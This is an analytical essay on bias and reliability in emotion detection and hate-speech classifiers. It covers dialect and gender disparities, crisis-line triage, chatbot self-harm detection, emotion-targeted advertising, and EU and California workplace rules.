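Developers usually reduce several annotators' labels to one by majority vote. If three of five annotators read "I love morning classes" as joyful and two as annoyed, the training data contains only the label *joy*, as it would if all five had agreed. A detector that outputs *annoyance* is then counted as wrong, although 40 per cent of the annotators chose that label. Mohammad warns that majority voting tends to preserve the attitudes of the majority group at the expense of others.

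A majority vote can eliminate correct answers that only one annotator gave, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that this loss can be large. Individual in-group and out-group annotators had similar average F1 scores, 0.30 and 0.28. After a majority vote among the three people in each group, the median post scored 0.29 for the in-group and 0 for the out-group. This means that on at least half of the posts, no emotion the writer had chosen won a majority in the out-group. The individual scores are means and the voted scores are medians, so they are not directly comparable.

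Keeping every label does not fully solve this. Mohammad notes that developers would also keep careless and racist labels, and would need a way to tell them from valid minority readings.

Newer language models still struggle to identify implicit emotions. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 480 items written by experts in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*. In English, GPT-5 identified 60 per cent of openly expressed emotions but only 32 per cent of hidden ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best English score for hidden emotions, 38 per cent. In one scenario, a senior employee dismisses a junior colleague's proposal as immature, and the colleague replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models labelled the junior colleague's emotion as grievance, while the experts' answer was aversion or dissatisfaction.

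That answer is debatable, and the test measures agreement with experts about invented people. GPT-5 and the other American models also scored much higher on hidden emotions in Chinese than in English (58 per cent in Chinese for GPT-5), so the English items may be harder or less well written. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better.

### Anger and African American English

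If annotators misread a group's way of speaking, a detector can learn the same mistake. Dorn, Chance and colleagues tested this for African American English in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025). They collected 5.8 million tweets posted in Los Angeles County between September 2010 and November 2014, and kept 2.7 million after removing very short tweets and those with links. A program scored each tweet for features of the dialect, such as habitual "be" ("I be out every Friday"), a missing "is" ("She a nurse") and slang. The score only approximates how much a tweet uses the dialect, and many African Americans do not speak the dialect.

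Annotators then rated 875 tweets, about half of them dialect-heavy, for seven emotions. For the dialect-heavy tweets, Dorn and colleagues counted only the ratings of in-group annotators, meaning African Americans fluent in the dialect. To show why this matters, they give the example of "You're a fool", which white readers may take as an insult but which is often banter in African American communities.

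SpanEmo, a popular fine-tuned model, had a false positive rate for anger of 25 per cent on tweets in General American English, the variety without noticeable ethnic or regional features. On tweets in African American English, the rate was 60 per cent. The three other models that performed reasonably well overall made fewer errors, but their error rates were also more than twice as high on the African American English tweets.

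| Model | False positive rate for anger, all labelled tweets | Rate on African American English relative to General American English |
|---|---:|---:|
| SpanEmo | 37% | 2.3 times |
| RobertaGo | 15% | 2.3 times |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 2.8 times |
| Latimer-4o-mini | 11% | 2.6 times |

GPT-4o-mini was also four times as likely to miss joy in the dialect-heavy tweets. Swearing may explain part of the pattern. Speakers of African American English can use profanity for emphasis, as in "some random-ass bar", and such words affected the models' predictions and the out-group annotators' labels more than the in-group annotators' labels. *Towards an Enhanced Understanding of Bias in Pre-trained Neural Language Models* (Anoop, Gangan and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "affective harm" for discrimination that links a group to particular emotions, and cites the "angry black woman" stereotype. Toxicity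 classifiers have a related problem with the dialect.

The 60 per cent figure calls for some caution because Dorn and colleagues counted anger as present whenever SpanEmo's score reached 0.05, a very low threshold. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false positives in both varieties and might have changed the ratio between them. But the threshold cannot explain the whole disparity, since GPT-4o-mini rated the emotions directly without this cut-off and its ratio was larger.

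A more serious limit is that the study had only three in-group annotators. Two of them labelled 76 per cent of the dialect-heavy tweets, and one person alone labelled the rest. They agreed well about anger, scoring 0.71 out of 1, but three people cannot represent all speakers of a dialect. The other tweets had more annotators, drawn from both groups. This difference probably did not create the gap, because in-group annotators saw more anger than the others did, which should have reduced how many of the models' anger flags counted as false. The tweets are also at least twelve years old and come from one county, so the exact rates may not hold for current slang or other cities.

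Dorn and colleagues then ran detectors over the full 2.7 million tweets and compared neighbourhoods. The detectors found more anger in neighbourhoods with a larger share of African American residents, with a median correlation of 0.27 across the models. They found less anger where the share of White residents was larger, with a correlation of −0.51. GPT-4o-mini and Latimer are missing from this analysis because the researchers ran them on only 2,500 tweets.

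This correlation is weaker evidence of error than the labelled sample. Nobody annotated all 2.7 million tweets, and people in different neighbourhoods may have had different things to be angry about. The median also includes models, such as Llama 3.1, whose agreement with the human annotators was close to chance. Still, the labelled sample makes bias a plausible explanation for at least part of the correlation.

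It also qualifies a common defence of emotion detection. Mohammad considers trends across large groups more reliable than judgements about individuals, because statistical inferences improve with more data. More data does help with random errors, which tend to cancel out. But suppose 10 per cent of tweets in each of two neighbourhoods are truly angry, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them but has SpanEmo's false positive rates. If everyone in the first neighbourhood writes General American English, the detector will label 32 per cent of its tweets angry. If half the tweets in the second are in African American English, it will label 47 per cent angry. Collecting more tweets would only make this false difference look more certain.

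Better training data might help, but the evidence so far is modest. Latimer is a version of GPT fine-tuned on material such as folk tales and community oral histories. Its disparity in false anger was 2.6, compared with 2.8 for GPT-4o-mini, and its disparity in missed joy was 3.5, compared with 4.

### Men, women and the same caption

People also judge emotions differently depending on who they think is showing them. In a 1976 experiment by Condry and Condry, observers who watched an infant's reaction tended to call it anger if they believed the infant was a boy and fear if they believed it was a girl. Language models could learn this kind of bias from human writing.

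*Angry Men, Sad Women* (2024) found that the models it tested attributed sadness to women 10,635 times and to men 6,886 times. They attributed pride to men more than twice as often as to women.

A later study, *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (Herbert, Sun and colleagues, 2025), found much less bias. The researchers took 1,000 captions describing people in photographs and changed only the gender, for example from "man" to "woman". They then asked six language models to choose from 26 emotions for each version. They conclude that most of the models show significant gender bias for at least one emotion.

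Their results don't support this conclusion. Of the 155 comparisons they could make, only 4 were statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, whereas about 8 would be expected by chance. If the tests were independent, a completely unbiased model tested on 26 emotions would have a 74 per cent chance of at least one significant result, but three of the six models, including GPT-5 mini, had none.

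The models may still have been biased. Herbert and colleagues compared the total number of times a model chose each emotion for men and for women, so opposite changes in different captions could have cancelled out. Their task also differed from the one in *Angry Men, Sad Women*, where, by their account, models were given a gender and had to say how they themselves would feel in a situation. A model might act out a stereotype in that role without applying it to a person in a caption.

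Herbert and colleagues also tried to remove bias from one model, Mistral. Telling it to disregard gender made little difference, and showing it examples in which men and women had the same emotions increased the number of significant results from one to five. Fine-tuning it on such examples left no significant results, but a drop from one to none is little evidence that fine-tuning removed the bias.

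In another test, they fine-tuned one copy of Mistral on captions about women and another on captions about men, then gave both the same 1,000 gender-neutral captions. The copy trained on captions about women detected suffering 79 times, and the other copy 20 times. The training captions differed in more than gender, so the gap may partly reflect what was happening in the photographs. But it shows how much 200 training examples can change a detector's output.

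Mohammad raises a similar concern about autistic people and people with alexithymia, who struggle to identify and describe their own feelings. Detectors implicitly cater to the neurotypical majority, so Mohammad wants developers to report results for these groups separately.

### Can outward signs reveal a feeling?

The errors described so far come from labels and data, which developers could in principle improve, but some psychologists doubt that outward signs can identify emotions reliably at all. The argument began with faces. Ekman held that people everywhere express certain emotions through similar facial expressions. A 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues concluded that facial movements alone do not reliably indicate emotions across the situations of daily life. According to *Emotion stereotypes in generative AI*, on the website for Barrett's book *How Emotions Are Made*,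 people in Western cultures scowl only about 35 per cent of the time when they are angry, and about half of all scowls do not express anger.

Defenders of emotion recognition can reply that an unreliable sign is still informative. If 20 people in a group of 200 are angry, then on Barrett's figures 7 of them scowl, and so do 7 of the other 180. Seeing a scowl therefore raises the probability of anger from 10 to 50 per cent. That could help a friend decide whether to ask what is wrong. But a security guard who treated every scowl as anger would be wrong about half of the people who scowled and would miss 13 of the 20 angry people.

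Defenders can also reply that six emotions are too few. Dorn and colleagues trace the 27 GoEmotions categories to research on the emotions that short videos evoked in viewers. That research supports using more than six categories, but it does not show that an observer can identify these emotions from a face.

The figures for scowling are not direct evidence about text. Mohammad finds little credible evidence that facial expressions reveal internal emotions, but a substantial body of work that treats language as a window into the mind. People can write "I'm furious", which is more specific than any facial expression. Barrett's broader point about variability does apply to text, because different people express the same emotion differently and use the same words for different emotions. Mohammad also finds no evidence that language reveals even a substantial portion of a person's emotional state.

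Some aspects of emotion are easier to detect from text than others. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) compared people's ratings of their own emotions with a program's estimates based on their accounts of their daily lives. The correlation was 0.67 for valence, 0.54 for dominance and only 0.24 for arousal. Squaring these figures shows that the estimates accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in valence ratings and 6 per cent in arousal ratings. A word-based method had correlations of 0.32 for valence and 0.02 for arousal. The program often correctly identified whether someone felt good or bad but estimated the intensity of the feeling poorly, which is a serious weakness in a tool meant to distinguish a bad day from an emergency.

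Researchers have begun to train emotion detectors to predict writers' own ratings of their feelings instead of strangers' impressions. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (2026) describes a system built for a competition on essays that US service-industry workers wrote over several years. The workers rated the valence and arousal of their own feelings for each essay. Training on such data brings a detector's predictions closer to what writers say they feel. The detector may work less well on other kinds of text, since people may describe their feelings more openly in an essay for researchers than in a message to a colleague.

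## Emotion detection in crisis support, advertising and the workplace

If a program gives a message a high score for distress, a crisis line volunteer may use the score to answer the writer sooner. An advertiser could use the same score to time a sales pitch, and an employer could use it to decide whom to promote. The program and its error rate may be the same in all three cases, but a mistake has different consequences and affects different people.

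### Deciding whom to answer first

Crisis lines rank messages because they often receive more than they can answer at once. Swaminathan, López and colleagues note in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (2023) that the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline could answer only about 30 per cent of its chats and 56 per cent of its texts in 2020. If volunteers take messages in the order they arrive, someone in immediate danger can wait behind people who are not.

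Crisis Text Line, a US nonprofit whose volunteers counsel people by text message, began in 2013 with a list of 50 words, such as "die" and "suicide". A texter who used any of them in their opening messages went to the top of the queue. According to Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives*, the list wrongly flagged messages such as "I'm not suicidal, just depressed" and missed others such as "I am walking towards the bridge".

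The organisation replaced the list with a model trained on conversations that counsellors had classed as high-risk in a survey afterwards. For each word or phrase *w*, the model uses pointwise mutual information, a measure of how strongly the phrase is associated with high risk:

PMI(w, high risk) = log₂ [P(w and high risk) / (P(w) × P(high risk))]

If a phrase occurs in 1 per cent of all conversations but 8 per cent of high-risk ones, the ratio is 8 and the PMI is 3. A phrase equally common in both has a PMI of 0. On more than 45,000 new conversations, the model produced 52 per cent fewer false alarms than the word list, but its miss rate was only 13 per cent lower. For a crisis line, missing fewer people in danger matters more than avoiding false alarms.

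Crisis Text Line later switched to neural networks. The organisation's *Detecting Crisis*, which describes the service in December 2017, reports that the new model identified 86 per cent of people at severe, imminent risk, but gives no figure for false alarms. According to Swaminathan and colleagues, machine learning cut the median wait for high-risk texters from 8 minutes to 3.

Ranking does not add counsellors, so moving one person forward moves others back. A false alarm makes someone else wait longer, and a missed case may result in a death. The technology researcher danah boyd, a founding board member of Crisis Text Line, struggled with this for years. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, boyd (2022) writes that the signals in opening messages can be biased. If a model misreads some dialects more than others, as several emotion detectors do, speakers of those dialects could wait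 longest. Serving everyone immediately would be better than ranking, boyd writes, but answering strictly in order of arrival would be worse when someone may be in the middle of a suicide attempt.

### What faster triage achieved

Swaminathan and colleagues give the most detailed account of a benefit. They built a system for a US telehealth provider whose patients sometimes report a crisis in a chat message to their clinician. A filter first discards messages that contain no listed crisis terms. A statistical model scores the rest, and any message scoring at least 0.01 goes to crisis specialists, who read it before anyone contacts the patient.

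If the scores are calibrated, a threshold of 0.01 makes sense when missing a crisis is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is reasonable here because a false alarm takes a specialist only a little time to read. In October 2022, about 1 in 180 of the 102,471 messages was about a real crisis. The researchers report that the system caught 97.5 per cent of these messages, and that 66 per cent of its flags were correct.

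The system's precision in an earlier test had been only 35 per cent, even though a third of the test messages were crises, a share that usually makes a classifier look better than it is. It wrongly flagged 88 per cent of the harmless messages, which came from the week before a patient's crisis, so many of them sounded troubled too. In ordinary use, it mostly had to distinguish crises from messages such as thank-you notes.

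The daily median time before a specialist assessed a flagged message was 8 to 13 minutes. Before the system was introduced, the provider's response time averaged over 9 hours. This compares a median with an average, which a few very long waits can inflate, and the study had no control group, but these problems do not easily explain such a large difference. The study did not measure hospital admissions or other health outcomes, so it is less clear whether patients were better off.

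The paper also gives two different figures for how many crises the filter discarded. Its error analysis gives 4, which contained phrases such as "tired of being alive" that were not on the list, but a table gives 28. If the table is right, the system caught at most 95 per cent of the crises.

### When an alarm brings the police

A false alarm does much more harm if it sends police to someone's home. *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning* (Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues, 2025) analyses 3,309 chats from Sahar, an Israeli hotline, all with some suicide risk. In 312 of them, volunteers and their supervisors had judged the danger imminent and involved the police or the online child protection bureau.

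The researchers' model was designed to identify these 312 from the language of the chats, and it had a precision of 46.7 per cent and a recall of 49.2 per cent. If Sahar had relied on the model alone to decide when to call the police, more than half the calls would have been about people its staff did not consider in immediate danger, and no call would have been made for about half of those they did. The labels record what staff decided rather than what happened to the person afterwards, so some of the model's apparent mistakes may have been correct predictions that staff had mislabelled.

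The study also shows that a crisis line using an emotion detector to rank people by how sad they sound could put the wrong person first. Mentions of a specific plan raised the odds that a chat was one of the imminent cases by 77 per cent, while expressions of depression lowered them by 19 per cent and expressions of emotional pain by 13 per cent. Sadness is still not a sign of safety, because everyone in the comparison was at some risk.

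At Crisis Text Line, people decide whether to call emergency services. *Text Psychometrics* describes how counsellors ask about suicidal thoughts, plans, access to means and timing, and bring in a supervisor if the risk is high. The supervisor may call emergency services if the texter is in immediate danger and cannot agree on a plan to stay safe.

### Crisis Text Line and Loris

According to boyd, many groups wanted to buy the conversations that trained Crisis Text Line's model, but the board refused. However, the organisation needed a steadier income, and its volunteers often said that their training helped them at work. The board therefore allowed the founder to start a for-profit company, Loris.ai, which would use lessons from crisis counselling to help businesses. Crisis Text Line kept a significant share in the company and gave it controlled access to conversations after removing identifying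 details. Loris made customer service software.

Politico reported on 28 January 2022 that Crisis Text Line was sharing conversation data with an AI company. EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, responded that commercial research on such messages "crosses an ethical line" even when identifying details are carefully removed. Crisis Text Line had defended itself by quoting EPIC's earlier description of it as "a model steward of personal data". According to The Verge's *Crisis Text Line stops sharing conversation data with AI company* (2022), EPIC replied that this praise concerned sharing data with academics and was based on a discussion, not a technical review.

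Within days, Crisis Text Line announced in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* (2022) that it had ended the data sharing and asked Loris to delete what it held. It maintained that the data had been secure and anonymous, and that Loris had not accessed any since the beginning of 2020. Trujillo (2025), writing as chief executive in *Response From Crisis Text Line*, adds that the organisation never gained financially from the relationship. She says its leaders had hoped to reduce stress for customers and employees elsewhere and perhaps to help fund the crisis service.

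This defence mostly concerns privacy, and even there it is incomplete. boyd acknowledges that someone might be able to identify texters from scrubbed conversations, which is why the organisation's research contracts forbid trying. But the critics' main objection was to what the data was used for, and removing names does not address that. WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line's Data Sharing* gives the hypothetical example of a texter who learns mid-conversation that the exchange will help a for-profit subsidiary build a customer-support tool, and who might then stop texting. Texters had received a link to the terms of service, but boyd assumed that nobody in crisis would read them.

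Objecting to every secondary use would go too far, because it would also rule out the triage model, which learns from one person's messages to help another. boyd defends that use because the people who benefit are also in crisis. Someone complaining to a retailer has a much weaker link to the people who wrote the messages. boyd voted for Loris hoping that teaching more people to respond with empathy would reduce the need for crisis lines, but now regrets the vote.

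The Loris arrangement could cause harm even if nobody misused the software and its predictions were correct, because people who expect a company to profit from their worst moments may decide not to write at all. We don't know how many people it deterred, if any.

### Distress in conversations with chatbots

Many people now tell a chatbot that they are in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which the Australian Psychological Society puts at 1.2 million people. OpenAI estimates that such signs, explicit or implicit, appear in only 0.05 per cent of messages.

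At that base rate, if a detector caught 90 per cent of these messages and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the others, 1 in 23 of its flags would be correct. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of the others, more than two-thirds of its flags would still be wrong. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and accepts some false positives to avoid missing too many real cases.

That is easy to justify if a flag only leads to an offer of help. Anthropic uses a classifier to flag possible suicidal thoughts, and fiction about suicide or self-harm, in conversations with its chatbot Claude. A flag brings up a banner with helplines and other sources of support, which a novelist can ignore. In tests by Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, Claude offered crisis resources when testers signalled self-harm, and continued to do so when they tried to change the subject.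 But the testers were giving signals on purpose, so we can infer little from the tests about how often the system misses people who are less direct.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult name a friend or relative as a trusted contact, who has to accept the role. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. Trained staff then review the case and decide whether to send the alert. OpenAI aims to complete these reviews within an hour. The alert gives the general reason for concern but no part of the conversation.

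A mistaken alert could embarrass the user or alarm a friend, and OpenAI concedes that an alert may not reflect what the person is going through. But the user chose the contact in advance and can remove them. The review also means that OpenAI's staff learn about something the user may have told only a machine.

Missed cases are harder for outsiders to see. OpenAI has attributed failures of its safeguards mostly to a classifier that underestimated how serious a conversation was. A message may also look harmless unless it is read with the rest of the conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates meant to help ChatGPT recognise risk that emerges over time.

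OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update reduced unsuitable responses about suicide and self-harm by 65 per cent. The company judged responses against its own guidelines, and the clinicians it consulted agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether a response was desirable. The figure does not measure how many people then called a helpline or were safer for having used the chatbot.

### Selling to insecure teenagers

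An advertiser has no commercial reason to care whether a distressed person feels better. In May 2017, *The Australian* reported on a leaked document that Facebook staff had prepared for an advertiser. According to the newspaper, the document described how Facebook could tell from teenagers' activity when they felt "insecure" or "worthless" and when they needed "a confidence boost".

Facebook called the report misleading and said that it did not offer tools for targeting people by emotional state. It said that the research used anonymous, aggregated data to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that nobody had used it to target ads. It also admitted that the work had not gone through its normal review process. The denial and the leaked document could both be true if Facebook could detect these moods but had not built the detection into its advertising system. A sales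 document may also exaggerate what the product can do.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at the company, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025 that Facebook had identified when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless and had shared this with advertisers. When a girl deleted a selfie, for example, she said advertisers could use that as a cue to sell her a beauty product. Meta, as the company is now called, rejected the testimony as false.

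Her account is evidence from someone who worked there, but it does not show how often such targeting took place or whether it led to sales. An outside researcher would need the company's targeting records to find out. A teenager who sees a make-up advertisement cannot tell whether she got it because of her age, her interests or a photograph she had just deleted.

An inaccurate detector would do little to protect the teenager. Suppose an advertiser pays 1 cent to show an advertisement and expects to make 10 cents from each insecure teenager who sees it, but nothing from the others. Showing it is profitable whenever the probability that the viewer is an insecure teenager is above 10 per cent, so the advertiser could profit even if the detector were wrong about most of its targets. The crisis specialists also tolerated many false alarms, but they did so because a patient they missed might die.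 The advertiser's calculation leaves out the harm to the teenager, which is greatest when the detector correctly identifies her as insecure.

European law restricts advertising that targets people's emotions in two ways. The EU's AI Act bans harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Under the Act's text, the vulnerability must come from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, so the ban could protect an insecure 14-year-old more readily than a heartbroken adult. The system must also distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm, which would be hard to prove for one advertisement. The EU's Digital Services Act is simpler to apply to teenagers because it bars online platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling.

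### Emotion monitoring at work

Employers can look for distress in webcam images, voices or written messages. In February 2024, CNBC reported that companies including Walmart, Delta and Starbucks were using software from Aware to analyse employees' messages in workplace chat programs. Aware's chief executive said that its sentiment analysis covered groups of staff and could not name individuals. Group-level results make it harder for a manager to act against one unhappy employee, but they give less protection in small teams.

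Vendors of workplace emotion detection claim that it improves safety and wellbeing. A system might detect that a driver is exhausted, or show that morale has collapsed in one department after a change of shifts. But a manager who learns that a clerk is miserable can reduce her workload or pass her over for promotion. An error that makes a calm employee look unstable can be just as harmful.

In *Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*, Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues (2023) analysed survey answers from 395 US adults. About a third saw no benefit to themselves, though some expected benefits such as mental health support. Roughly half worried about privacy, and a third about unfair employment decisions. Many of the answers described imagined situations rather than actual experiences, so the study is better evidence of how workers would react to emotion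 monitoring than of its effects.

Several participants expected to hide their feelings from the system. An employee who knows that software is scoring her messages can write more cheerfully. This adds to her work and makes the scores less accurate. The people in most distress may even look the happiest, in which case a wellbeing programme would miss those who most need its help. The company could give staff an anonymous questionnaire instead, although they would have to believe that it was anonymous.

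### Does the European ban cover written messages?

According to the European Commission's page, the AI Act prohibits emotion recognition in workplaces and education institutions from February 2025. The ban covers less text-analysis software than this description suggests.

Article 5 of the Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and education institutions, without specifying the kind of data used. But Article 3 defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 limit the ban to biometric data too. Under the guidelines, the ban doesn't cover a system that infers emotion from written text to determine an article's tone, but it does cover inferring emotion from the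 way somebody types, because typing rhythm is biometric data.

Under the Commission's interpretation, an employer in the EU may not use software to detect a clerk's sadness from her voice, face or typing rhythm, but the ban does not stop it from analysing the words she typed. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret Article 5 more broadly. The guidelines' example about an article's tone is also quite different from reading a clerk's private messages.

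Article 5 exempts systems intended for medical or safety reasons, but the Commission interprets this exemption narrowly too. It does not include general monitoring of stress or systems for detecting burnout or depression at work. The ban therefore covers many of the products vendors sell as wellbeing tools, at least when they rely on biometric data.

The Commission's page lists AI tools for managing workers as high-risk, separately from emotion recognition. Software that evaluates employees by scoring the text of their messages could therefore come under the Act's high-risk rules, which regulate such software without forbidding it, even though the ban does not apply.

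### California's AB 1883

California's ban is broader than the EU's. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it into law as AB 1883 on 30 September 2026. The statute, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), prohibits employers from using AI-based workplace surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict anyone's emotional state, or to collect data from their nervous systems. The ban is not limited to biometric data, although ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes it that way. The statute's definition of a surveillance tool explicitly includes systems that collect employees' communications. Software that scores a clerk's messages for sadness would therefore be illegal in California, though the EU's ban probably wouldn't cover it.

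The law covers public and private employers. It exempts developing aircraft for US airspace and developing products or services for national security, military, space or defence purposes, but only where the tool is reasonably necessary to comply with a federal law, regulation or binding contract.

A separate clause about safety is harder to interpret. Under it, the section does not prohibit a surveillance tool "to ensure safety", or one that does not infer emotions or collect neural data. An employer could argue that this permits emotion detection whenever the aim is safety. According to the California Assembly's analysis of an earlier draft, that version allowed safety tools only if they did not use AI to infer emotions. Legislators later removed that condition, which supports the employer's argument. But a broad safety exception could undo much of the ban, since almost any employer can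 describe a distressed worker as a safety concern. A court or the state's Labor Commissioner will have to decide.

The penalty is up to $500 for each violation. The statute does not specify whether monitoring 200 employees counts as one violation or 200, so the maximum could be $500 or $100,000. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law and can seek injunctions and punitive damages. According to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*, a Senate amendment removed employees' right to sue, although the final text allows a penalty to go to the employee. Since many employees will not know that software is scoring them, enforcement may depend on a complaint from someone inside the company.

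AB 1883 sets no start date of its own. By California's usual rule, it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### A duty to assess emotions

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and engage users emotionally, such as companion chatbots. The rules would require providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and to step in when they found extreme emotions or addiction. If a user explicitly talked about suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation and the provider would have to notify a guardian or emergency contact.

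The proposal resembles OpenAI's Trusted Contact but would give users less choice. An adult can use ChatGPT without naming a contact, whereas the draft would require companion chatbots to monitor every user's emotions. Such monitoring could reach people who are too isolated or too unwell to opt in. It would also give the provider a continuing record of when each user is lonely and how attached they have become, information that advertisers would want.

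## How hate-speech classifiers work and whom they misjudge

A hate-speech classifier can harm the same people in two ways, by removing their harmless posts (over-moderation) and by leaving up attacks on them (under-moderation). Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) point out in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* that these mistakes punish likely victims of abuse and spare the abusers. Both mistakes can start with how developers define hate speech and look for examples of it.

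### Hate speech, offensive language and toxicity

Hate speech, as Fasching and Lelkes (2025) define it in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, is communication that disparages people for characteristics such as race, ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation, which laws and platform rules call protected characteristics. Offensive language is language many people find rude, such as swearing, whether or not it attacks anyone. Toxicity, in Perspective API's sense, is rude or unreasonable language likely to drive people away.

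These categories overlap, but none of them contains the others:

| Comment | Hateful? | Rude? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat: "Anyone from the mosque who comes to the fair on Saturday will regret it." | Yes | No rude words |
| Quotation: "A man on the bus told me to go back where I came from." | No | No, but it repeats a hostile phrase |
| Rebuttal: "Only an idiot would say that immigrants don't belong here." | No | Yes |
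| Reclaimed slur: "We fought hard for queer rights." | No | No |

A reclaimed slur is an insult that members of the insulted group have adopted for themselves. A filter that checks only for hostile words could easily miss the threat and flag the other three comments.

Merging hate speech with offensive language changes what a classifier learns. One widely used dataset, which Thomas Davidson and others published in 2017, contains 24,783 tweets. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that crowdworkers labelled 1,430 of them hate speech, 19,190 offensive but not hateful, and 4,163 neither. If a developer merged the first two labels into "toxic", that category would contain about 13 offensive tweets for every hateful one, and the classifier would mostly learn to recognise swearing.

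Merging hate speech and offensive language into one "toxic" label would also make the classifier look better than it is, because offensive tweets far outnumber hate speech and would dominate the score. Davidson and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the three separate labels. It was right 96 per cent of the time when it called a tweet offensive but only 32 per cent of the time when it called one hate speech, and it missed almost half of the hate speech.

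Newer language models still misclassify some abuse as hate speech. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four of them on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test sentences from 2021. All four models got the same 26 sentences wrong, and 24 of these attacked an individual or a target without protected status, as in "You are human garbage". HateCheck labels such sentences non-hateful because they don't attack a protected group, but a moderator enforcing a general rule against abuse would flag them too.

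### What a keyword search teaches a classifier

Many datasets begin with a keyword search because harmful posts are rare, making up at most about 3 per cent of tweets according to Garg, Masud and colleagues' survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022). The 2017 dataset came from a search for terms in Hatebase, an online list of hate-speech vocabulary. An earlier dataset, by Waseem and Hovy, started from 17 terms. Most of its sexist tweets came from arguments about an Australian television show, and most of its racist tweets attacked Muslims. A classifier trained on these tweets could learn patterns specific to that show while learning very little about racism towards other groups.

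Davidson and colleagues used logistic regression, a method that gives every word or short phrase a weight. In a simplified version, the score of a comment with words 1 to *n* is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

Here *b* is a constant and each *w* is the weight of one word. Training raises the weights of words that are more common in the hateful examples. Suppose *b* is −3 and the words in "I am a tall man" all have a weight of 0. The sentence then scores 0.05. If the word "gay" appears in the training data mostly as an insult, its weight might be 4, and "I am a gay man" would score 0.73.

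Dixon and colleagues found this kind of error in Perspective in 2018. According to Davidson and colleagues' summary of the study, the classifier had learned from comments on Wikipedia discussion pages, where words such as "gay" were overrepresented among the toxic examples, and it tended to give high toxicity scores to harmless statements, including "I am a gay man". Dixon and colleagues proposed balancing the training data, which a developer can do by adding harmless sentences that contain the same words.

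More complex classifiers take the words around "gay" into account, but they too need examples of both uses. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, cite HateCheck's original results from 2021. The four systems tested, two of them commercial, correctly classified only 18 to 40 per cent of harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, but almost all of those with harmless swearing. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that the training data contained plenty of friendly swearing but few friendly uses of slurs. This is plausible, although they did not inspect the data.

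### African American English

Dialect can mislead a classifier in much the same way. Sap and colleagues found that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6 per cent, but gave "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in African American English, a score of 95 per cent.

To find out how common such errors were, Davidson and colleagues trained a classifier on each of five Twitter datasets, including the 2017 dataset that Davidson and Weber had helped build. They ran the classifiers on tweets by people who mostly wrote in African American English and by people who mostly used language associated with white Americans. A program had estimated each writer's variety of English from word patterns it had learned by matching tweets' locations with census data.

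| Training data | Category | Flagged, African American English | Flagged, white-aligned English | Ratio |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Davidson and others, 2017 | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson and others, 2017 | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Founta and others, 2018 | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta and others, 2018 | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| Waseem and Hovy, 2016 | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
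| Waseem and Hovy, 2016 | Racism | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5 |

Racism in the Waseem and Hovy data was the only category in the study that the classifiers assigned significantly more often to white-aligned tweets.

Nobody had labelled the tweets in this comparison, so some of the difference could reflect what people wrote. One reclaimed racial slur, for example, appeared in 2.25 per cent of the African American English tweets and 0.15 per cent of the others. Davidson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained the same word. In most cases the gap shrank but did not disappear.

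Sap and colleagues compared classifiers with human labels and found that, in the 2017 data, annotators were more likely to have called a tweet offensive the more it resembled African American English (correlation 0.42). A classifier trained on these labels had a false positive rate for the *offensive* label of 46.3 per cent on African American English and 9.0 per cent on white-aligned English.

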